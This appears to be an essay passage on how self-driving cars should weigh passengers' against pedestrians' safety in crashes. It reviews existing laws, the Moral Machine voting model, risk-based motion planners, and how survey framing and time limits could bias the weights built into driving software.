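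Slower driving prevents many such crashes. At 30 km/h, the same car would stop in about 6 metres and miss the child. But if the child might appear only 3 metres ahead, the car would have to pass the van at less than 20 km/h. To always be able to stop in time, a car would have to crawl past every parked vehicle, and even then its brakes could fail or another driver could push it into someone. Choosing how much to slow down also trades the pedestrian's safety against the passenger's time.

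Self-driving cars hit people, according to Waymo's own figures. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) reports that Waymo has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. Neither fact shows that any car has had to choose between victims, since a car may have no time to do anything except brake.

Himmelreich makes a more careful case for doubting the dilemmas. They require a collision that the car can't avoid and enough control for the car to determine who is harmed, and he argues that these conditions rarely occur together. If the car has suffered a major failure, it probably can't steer reliably. If it is working and travelling slowly, it may be able to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger. If it is going fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it may have too little control to choose.

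Himmelreich says this worry depends on engineering facts he can't settle. It makes the usual case, in which either one passenger or one pedestrian is certain to die, look especially unlikely. But the slow car still has a choice, because it could accept some risk of injuring its passenger to reduce the risk of killing a pedestrian.

Survey respondents also have much more information than a car does. Hölzer writes that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always determine how many people are present. Children are harder to detect because they are small, which can put them at a disadvantage even if no one chose a rule against them. A legislator would have to decide how much of this unequal treatment to permit.

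Even very rare dilemmas could add up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At an illustrative rate of one dilemma every 12 billion miles, that would mean 1,000 dilemmas a year. Himmelreich agrees that rarity alone doesn't justify dismissing them, because manufacturers must prepare their cars for unavoidable collisions anyway.

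Hölzer wants cars to brake by default until they can manage the uncertainties of swerving. He works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote as a doctoral candidate and gives the views as his own. He argues that swerving makes sense only if the car can predict the result, and that other road users may react unpredictably or be hidden from its sensors. A car that leaves the road may also meet uneven surfaces or obstacles, or roll over.

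This is a sensible engineering rule, but it still affects who is put at risk. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that AVs divide risk among road users even in ordinary traffic, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the ethical question. Hard braking can protect a pedestrian in front of the car but endanger a motorcyclist behind it.

### Why experts might still want to know

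Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, accept in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that ethicists' training lets them think more deeply and justify their conclusions, whereas laypeople's intuitions are often uninformed. They reply with a general form of the adoption argument, in which people who reject a rule refuse to use the machines that follow it, a refusal they call the "ethical opt-out".

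Under this argument, officials use surveys only to learn how a policy will fare, so the third step in Harris's list is no longer necessary. If the public dislikes the experts' rule, a government could change it or try to persuade people to accept it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan don't say which would be better, but point out that officials need to know what people think in either case.

The evidence that a crash rule would deter riders is still thin, but people can also opt out through politics. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan mention that Americans could elect judges who oppose sentencing algorithms. Pedestrians could similarly vote for councillors who want AVs off their streets.

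They reply to the criticism that crash dilemmas are unrealistic by saying that each dilemma stands for a pattern across many journeys. Over millions of miles, one car model might kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another might kill one for every seven. Regulators would then have to decide whether the difference was acceptable. Many have already banned "killer grilles", the metal bars on the front of some cars, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

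The grilles support the case for experts at least as well as the case for surveys, since regulators could identify the problem from injuries alone. The ratios also need careful presentation. Suppose that over the same distance, one car killed 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians, and a second killed 2 passengers and 14 pedestrians. The second car's ratio is more unequal, but it is safer for both groups. People who saw only the ratios might choose the first car, which kills more pedestrians.

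Asking the public about crash rules may do harm. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the project discourages people from adopting the technology it is meant to help. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan acknowledge that such studies could frighten the public, especially when they get a lot of media attention. If so, a survey that measures reluctance to ride may also increase it. But hiding the issue would be hard to defend to someone whose car later had to apply a rule they had never heard of.

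Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, gives a different reason for experts to direct the discussion. She argues that people who understand the mathematics of how these vehicles learn will find other design choices that matter far more morally. The public can't give an opinion on choices it doesn't know about, so experts would have to identify them first. Experts could then explain who would be safer and who would be in more danger as a result of each choice.

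### What the law has settled

Several governments have already made rules in this area. The table gives the main provisions, using Hölzer's account of the German and UN texts.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it rank passengers and pedestrians? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving | Systems must avoid and reduce harm, put human life above other interests, and not weigh lives by personal characteristics | No |
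| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A car may swerve only if this is at least as safe for occupants and other road users as braking, hits nobody in its new path and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Manufacturers must not put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside | It rules out putting passengers first |
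| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety principles must aim for AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall | No |
| US federal vehicle safety standards | Requirements for vehicles and their equipment | No |

Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics clearly covers age and gender. It is much less clear whether being inside the car counts as a personal characteristic, since the same person can be a passenger and a pedestrian on the same day. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could try to justify favouring passengers or pedestrians. The duty to reduce harm might support saving the larger group, but the provision doesn't state whether the number of people matters when every option endangers someone's life.

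The German rule has the political authority that Himmelreich and Etienne want. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats on a Bundestag committee voted to recommend an amended bill. The AfD and the Left voted against it, and the Greens abstained. But legislators also have their own interests. In its bill, the government told the Bundestag that further delay would endanger Germany's leading position in developing these vehicles. That is a reason to pass a law quickly, but it doesn't help decide who should bear the danger.

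The UN rule applies to cars whose human driver must be ready to take over. Hölzer points out that a request to take over is useless moments before a crash, so the car still has to act. The rule looks neutral, but its effect depends on how regulators read the phrase "vehicle occupants and other road users".

Suppose that braking leaves a pedestrian with a 20% chance of dying and the passenger with none. Swerving onto an empty verge would cut the pedestrian's risk to 2% but give the passenger a 1% risk. If regulators add the risks together, swerving is much safer and the car may do it. If they require swerving to be at least as safe for each group separately, the car must stay on course, because swerving would make the passenger slightly worse off. On this second reading, a rule worded to treat both groups alike would leave the pedestrian with a 20% risk of death to spare the passenger a 1%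 risk.

The EU rule comes closest to answering the question. It prohibits a passenger-first car but doesn't require a pedestrian-first one, so a manufacturer could comply by weighing everyone equally. It also requires manufacturers to consider road users' vulnerability. The rule appears in a technical regulation for approving vehicles, where few members of the public would look for it.

British law leaves more room for shifting risk between groups. Its two aims concern overall safety, which can improve even as one group becomes less safe. Suppose AVs reduced deaths among vehicle occupants from 50 to 20 but raised deaths among pedestrians from 50 to 60. Total deaths would still fall from 100 to 80. Hölzer warns about this kind of shift, and the Act's general aims don't clearly rule it out.

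In voluntary guidance issued in 2016, the US federal road safety agency asked manufacturers to consider ethical conflicts and to develop their algorithms openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. In the 2017 version, also voluntary, the agency dropped ethics from its list of safety elements and left the subject for further research.

If lawmakers set no crash rule and leave the matter to existing law, American liability law may still influence how cars behave. Himmelreich notes that damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer that wanted to limit its costs would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. No legislature voted for that result, and few survey respondents would probably approve of it.

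### How governments word their own questions

Legislators who rely on experts often consult the public too, and then face the same wording problem as the survey researchers. Britain is the clearest current case. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that on 17 June 2026 the government published its analysis of an earlier call for evidence and opened a consultation on draft principles. Officials will use the final principles to decide which vehicles may drive themselves on public roads.

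The UK government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The law firm expects the full authorisation system to be in place in the second half of 2027. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, noted that the government released its workshop research on "careful and competent" driving alongside the consultation. Ministers thus had evidence from organisations, written responses and a deliberative study, none of which bound them to a particular rule.

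According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps*, officials asked in the earlier call for evidence how the principles might be used, how the safety standard might be described and how safety performance can be measured.

These phrases favour neither passengers nor pedestrians and give respondents no role to imagine, so they come closest to an observer framing. But they present safety as a single quantity. Someone who reads "safety performance" will probably think of crashes per million miles, and may never ask which road users are having fewer crashes. A respondent could still raise the issue when describing the standard, but a pedestrian charity is more likely to think of it than a person filling in the form at home.

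The UK government's 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, instead asks for views on a draft, so respondents begin with principles that officials have already chosen. They can comment on these more easily than they can notice what is missing. The invitation is admirably open, since members of the public "do not need technical expertise" to respond. But the people who answer will be those who heard about it and cared enough to write, much as the Moral Machine's players chose themselves, so officials would be wrong to count the responses as votes.

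A consultation can be useful without a representative sample, because one person with a good argument can point out a flaw that many others missed. But it must draw attention to the choice. Officials could ask, "Should AVs have to be safer for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for their passengers, or only safer overall?" They could add the example in which total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise. Some people would object that this wording favours pedestrians, and the government could test that by giving half the respondents an example in which passengers are worse off instead.

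## How survey answers would become driving software

A consultation produces percentages and written comments, which a car cannot use directly. Its software compares possible paths many times a second by giving each one a numerical score. Someone therefore has to convert the public's answers into numbers the software can use, and any effect of the question's framing can carry over into those numbers. Researchers have proposed two main ways to do this. One treats an unavoidable crash as an election between outcomes, and the other includes everyone's risk in each path's score.

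### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that could choose who dies. It would act only when the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter. The team worked with 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people. The system has four steps:

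1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The software describes each outcome with 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally and how many there are of each character.
2. The software learns a set of weights for each person. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to give the outcome a score.
3. It averages everyone's weights into a single set.
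4. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and picks the highest.

The model gives a person with weights *b* a probability of Φ(*b*·(*x* − *z*)) of preferring an outcome with features *x* to one with features *z*. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the outcomes' scores, *b*·*x* and *b*·*z*, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one unit gives about 84%, and a lead of two gives about 98%. The software chooses the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

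The averaging is necessary because a car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in this kind of model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties under most familiar voting rules, so there is no need to choose among those rules. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

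This test shows that the shortcut reproduces the models' vote, but not that the models match the people. In a simulation with invented voters, the system identified the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real players averaged 14 comparisons each. The team acknowledges that this may be too few and that some players may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believes that much of this noise "cancels out" when the system combines everyone's answers.

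### Why a shared role effect does not average out

Averaging survey answers cancels errors only if they point in different directions. Suppose each person's measured preference for sparing the pedestrian has three parts: their considered preference, a shift *s* caused by the role they were given, and a random error. Across many people, the random errors average out to almost nothing, but if everyone had the same role, the average still contains all of *s*.

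A larger sample doesn't reduce a role effect. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 respondents and less than 0.1 with 1.3 million, but a ten-point role effect shifts the result by ten points in both surveys. The larger survey only makes the shifted result look more precise.

Voting can also turn a modest shift in answers into a complete reversal, because the system always chooses the option with the most votes. Frank and colleagues' hurried laboratory participants mostly spared the pedestrians in the pedestrian's role and mostly sacrificed them in the passenger's role. If these were the answers to a single dilemma, a car built on the pedestrian-role answers would never sacrifice the pedestrian in that dilemma, while one built on the passenger-role answers always would. Where both roles have the same majority, the framing would not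 change the car's choice.

A modeller could try to subtract the role effect, but this requires a survey that recorded each person's role. The Moral Machine could not do so because it assigned none. Even with that record, the modeller would learn only how much answers differ between roles. To remove the effect, the modeller would have to decide where between those answers the unbiased one lies, which is the same choice of weights that a role-balanced survey leaves open.

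Changing who votes would not correct for a slanted question either. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a system in which one model per country votes, and tests rules that share influence proportionally over many decisions. Such rules could stop one bloc of countries from winning every time, but if people everywhere answered the same question, every country's model would contain its slant.

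### Planners that spread risk

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. A self-driving car has to rely mostly on these, because it is seldom certain that anyone will die. A second group of researchers therefore starts from the motion planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, describes a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, scores the rest for risk, comfort and progress, and picks the one with the best total score. If every path exceeds the maximum, it chooses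 by risk alone. It repeats the process a moment later.

The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It leaves out age and gender. Much of a pedestrian's higher estimated harm comes from the physics of the collision, not from a judgement that pedestrians matter more. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a speed change of about 34 km/h for the pedestrian and less than 2 km/h for the car, so the pedestrian's estimated harm is far higher.

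Four principles determine the cost of risk:

- Average risk: the planner prefers paths with less risk per person.
- Equality: it penalises large differences between people's risks.
- The worst-off: it penalises the most severe possible harm, even if that harm is unlikely.
- Responsibility: it gives less weight to the risk of people who have helped to create the danger. Everyone in a motor vehicle gets a small reduction of this kind, based on the vehicle's mass.

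In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, later used similar principles to train a system by trial and error on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. Another later study, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, reports simulations of 683 scenarios in which the car also estimated how dangerous its movements would look to other road users.

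| Planner and comparison | Risk to the car itself | Risk to other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geisslinger and colleagues: ethical against selfish | Similar | Lower | Much lower, but still higher than the car's |
| Li and Okhrin: ethical against selfish, strictest risk limit | 0.029 against 0.041 | 0.071 against 0.099 | No separate figure |
| *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*: collective against egoistic | 7.5% to 8.7% higher | 8.4% to 22.3% lower | No separate figure |

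The table is only tentative evidence that a planner can protect people outside the car while adding little risk for those inside. Geisslinger and colleagues based their comparison on the 100 highest risks for each group. When they added up the harm from crashes that occurred in the simulations, the total for people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute this partly to the small number of crashes.

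Li and Okhrin found that their ethical system also lowered the car's own risk under the two stricter of three risk limits. Under the loosest limit, the car's risk was lower with the selfish system (0.025 against 0.031). Only the first comparison separates pedestrians and cyclists from people in other vehicles, so the other two don't measure whether a planner protects people on foot.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a fully altruistic planner, which considered only the risk to others, produced the highest total risk because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

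Public opinion would enter these systems through the weights assigned to different principles. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted their principles equally as an example, but wrote that the real values should come from a "social consensus". They planned to ask users which settings they preferred. If the survey asked those users to imagine themselves as passengers, that framing would directly affect the weights.

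### The weight that decides between two paths

A simplified example shows how much a car's choice of path can depend on one weight in its planner. Suppose the car must choose between two paths, and the risks are the chances of death for one person inside the car and one person outside it.

| Path | Risk inside the car | Risk outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.015 |

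Let *w* be the weight given to risk outside the car relative to risk inside it. The weighted risk is 0.02 + 0.01*w* for path A and 0.01 + 0.015*w* for path B. The planner picks the path with the lower weighted risk, so it picks A only when *w* is greater than 2.

| Weight on outside risk | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.025 | B |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.055 | A |

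Compared with path B, path A raises the passenger's risk by 0.01 to lower the pedestrian's by 0.005. B has the lower total risk, the smaller gap between the two people and the lower risk for whoever is worse off, so ordinary concern for safety and equality favours it. A is justified only if the person outside the car deserves extra protection. A planner could give that protection through the responsibility principle, but only by discounting the passenger's risk by more than half.

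Vote shares cannot determine *w*, because they measure how many people give the pedestrian more weight than the passenger, not how much more. Suppose 70% of respondents would save the pedestrian when the car must kill either one pedestrian or one passenger. If they all set *w* at 1.1, none of them would want path A, but if they all set it at 10, all of them would. Dividing 70 by 30 gives 2.33 in both cases, so using that ratio as *w* does not justify choosing path A.

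Noothigattu and colleagues make the same point about a project on kidney donation. They write that if people prefer to give a kidney to a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

Dividing the shares would also make the car's choice depend on which role participants were given. Among the same hurried participants, the ratio of those who spared the pedestrians to those who sacrificed them is about 2.1 in the pedestrian's role, so the car would take path A, and about 0.8 in the passenger's role, so it would take path B.

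Dilemmas with unequal numbers are more informative. Someone who would let two passengers die to save one pedestrian appears to give the pedestrian more than twice the weight of a passenger. But this person may be following a rule against running people over, without weighing lives against each other. Using the answer in a planner also assumes that people consider a 1% risk of death one hundredth as bad as a certain death, which experiments would need to test.

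### Asking about chances instead of certain deaths

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, which Kahl (2021) describes in detail in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, a car suddenly meets a pedestrian in the road. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it swerves, the pedestrian is safe, but the car may hit a bystander. Some participants read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that it was unknown.

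More people wanted the car to swerve as the danger to the pedestrian rose, but when the risk was 50% either way, they leaned towards staying in the lane. When the risk to a bystander from swerving was unknown, most wanted an AV to stay even if staying had an 80% chance of killing the pedestrian, although they did not hold human drivers to the same standard. If the bystander's true risk was 50%, staying would kill 30 more people than swerving in every 100 such emergencies.

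Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected harm. In their second experiment, participants judged a car that had already hit someone, and knowing the outcome affected their opinion of staying in the lane less than their opinion of swerving. A manufacturer would therefore find this default easier to defend after a crash. However, the experiments involved a choice between risking a pedestrian and risking a bystander, so they don't measure how much weight people give to passengers' safety.

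Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 Germans about everyday driving. Each person saw an AV travelling between two other road users and used a slider to move it left or right. Moving it closer to one side raised the small chance of a collision there, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Some participants imagined sitting in the AV, and others saw an empty AV.

On average, people moved the AV away from the vehicle with more occupants. They moved it about as far when they imagined being in the AV, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the AV, so few could have accepted the extra risk unknowingly. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

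This is encouraging for anyone worried about self-protective bias. This result and the virtual-reality scene in which nearly everyone steered at a parked van suggest that a participant's role matters less when nobody faces certain death. But Krügel and Uhl did not ask anyone to imagine being the cyclist or a person in one of the other cars. It is also easy to accept a tiny extra risk in a drawing, and they suggest repeating the study with real money at stake.

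A slider can reveal how much worse someone considers one collision than another, which a vote share can't. Suppose that moving slightly to the right lowers the risk of a collision on the left by 1% of its current value and raises the risk on the right by the same percentage. Someone who stops where the left risk is one in a million and the right risk is two in a million is treating a collision on the left as twice as bad. If they considered it any worse, they would have kept moving right.

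Researchers could use a survey to find *w* in a similar way. They could offer a path that adds 10 in a million to the passenger's risk and vary how much it reduces the pedestrian's. A person who accepts the path only if it cuts the pedestrian's risk by at least 5 in a million has a *w* of 2. Researchers would still need to ask this in every role and test different wordings, since "5 in a million" and "half the risk" can describe the same change.

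### Where a rule could act on a learned system

Engineers have usually proposed a simpler response to unavoidable crashes. Kahl quotes an engineer working on AVs who said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". The engineer's reason, much like Hölzer's, was that swerving involves more uncertainty than braking. Krügel and Uhl note that Google and later Waymo also patented a method that compares the available actions by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. The companies have therefore considered this method, but the patents don't establish that their cars use it.

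Many current driving systems learn much of their behaviour from recorded driving and simulation. They may contain no line of code that compares a passenger with a pedestrian. When a collision is unavoidable, such a system generally chooses its path as it does in ordinary traffic, based on its training and safety checks. Companies publish little about who bears the resulting danger. A legislator who wants the software to give pedestrians' safety a particular weight relative to passengers' could try to impose it in three places.

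One is the training objective, the set of rewards and penalties from which the system learns. Li and Okhrin gave their system 25 points for reaching its destination and deducted 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. They chose these numbers themselves, but a survey could supply different ones. Changing a penalty does not guarantee that the car will behave accordingly. Dangerous moments were so rare in the training data that the researchers had to replay them more often before the system learned to stay within its risk limit. When they removed the system's memory of the preceding moments, training it to protect everyone left other road users in more danger than training it to protect itself (0.213 against 0.158).

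A system that only imitates recorded drivers has no explicit penalties to adjust. It learns how those drivers, who weren't surveyed, balanced their own safety against other people's.

A separate safety check is easier to inspect. The program examines each path the learned system proposes and rejects those that break a fixed limit. For example, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner forbids overtaking a cyclist if the risk is too high and the car can stay behind. A legislator could use such a check to enforce a ban on putting passengers first. But in an unavoidable collision every path may fail the check, so the program also needs an instruction for that case.

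Regulators could also use test scenarios, without inspecting the software. They could run thousands of simulated emergencies and record the risk to people inside and outside the car. They could then infer the car's weight, as the two-path example shows. If a car takes the path that protects the pedestrian when this requires a *w* above 2, but not when it requires a *w* above 3, its effective weight is between 2 and 3. This would work even if no engineer had chosen a weight.

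Tests of this kind can show how a car behaves, but not how the company chose its penalties. If a company asked people to answer a survey as passengers and based its penalties on their answers, an inspector would see only the penalties, and the company could truthfully say they came from a public survey.

### Who chooses the question

Frank and colleagues recommend that surveys balance the answers of everyone affected and control how long people have to respond. They say the choice of time limit can be "moral but also strategic", and warn that a manufacturer could easily get more emotional, rule-based answers by giving people less time.

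In Study 3, participants chose between sparing two passengers and sparing one pedestrian, so anyone who spared the pedestrian appeared to set *w* above 2.

| Role | Spared the pedestrian when hurried | Spared the pedestrian with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 95.7% | 40.0% |
| Passenger | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| Onlooker | 73.6% | 57.8% |

A company that used the five-second version could report a large majority for a weight above 2 in any of the three roles and program its cars to take path A. With the thirty-second version, it would find no such majority in two of the roles. The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a company that wanted to protect its customers would have good reason to use the thirty-second version.

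Varying both the time allowed and the role people take gives the survey's designer even more influence. In Study 1, 17.5% of hurried people in the pedestrian's role sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 42.2% of people in the passenger's role who had more time. Moving the passenger to the back seat in the drawing might raise that share further. None of these choices would look dishonest in a report, and a company could try several versions privately before publishing one.

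Frank and colleagues want the survey to make everyone decide quickly or everyone decide slowly, because the speed largely determines which kind of moral reasoning people use. That is a good reason to test both speeds, so the public can see when the choice of time limit decides the result.

Ministries and pedestrian charities also have an interest in the outcome, so an independent body could run the survey after both carmakers and pedestrian groups have had a chance to challenge the wording.

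### Safeguards between the survey and the car

The most basic safeguard is for the organisers to fix and publish the survey's wording, pictures, roles, time limits and sampling plan before anyone sees an answer. They should also publish the formula for turning answers into weights by then, because anyone who can choose the formula afterwards can change the car's behaviour without changing any responses.

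They should then report the results for each role and adopt only the answers that hold in all of them. For weights, this produces a range. If the median *w* is 1.2 among people in the passenger's role, 1.8 among onlookers and 2.6 among people in the pedestrian's role, the range is 1.2 to 2.6.

| Weight needed to justify protecting the person outside | Majority in each role | What the car should do |
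|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | All in favour | Protect the person outside |
| Between 1.2 and 2.6 | The roles disagree | Follow the stated default |
| Above 2.6 | All against | Do not add to the passenger's risk |

Path A requires a weight above 2, which is in the disputed range, so the survey would not settle that choice, though it would settle many others. As Study 3 shows, agreement across roles is not enough if it disappears when people have more time, so an answer should also hold under each time limit before anyone builds it into a car.

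For disputed cases, legislators need to choose a default and state it publicly. The best-supported default is to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane, leaving it only for a path the car can tell is clear. Engineers can implement this reliably, and Meder and colleagues found that people consider it reasonable. It is still a crash rule, so the government should defend it as a choice rather than present it as neutral.

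Reviewing a rule after deployment is hard because serious crashes are rare. At the rate Waymo's cars have injured pedestrians so far, a regulator would need nearly 14 billion miles of driving under each of two rules to reliably detect a 20% difference in such crashes. Regulators would therefore also have to study near misses and repeat the simulated tests. They should do both after every major software update, because retraining can change how a car in effect weighs pedestrians' safety against passengers', even if the rule stays the same.
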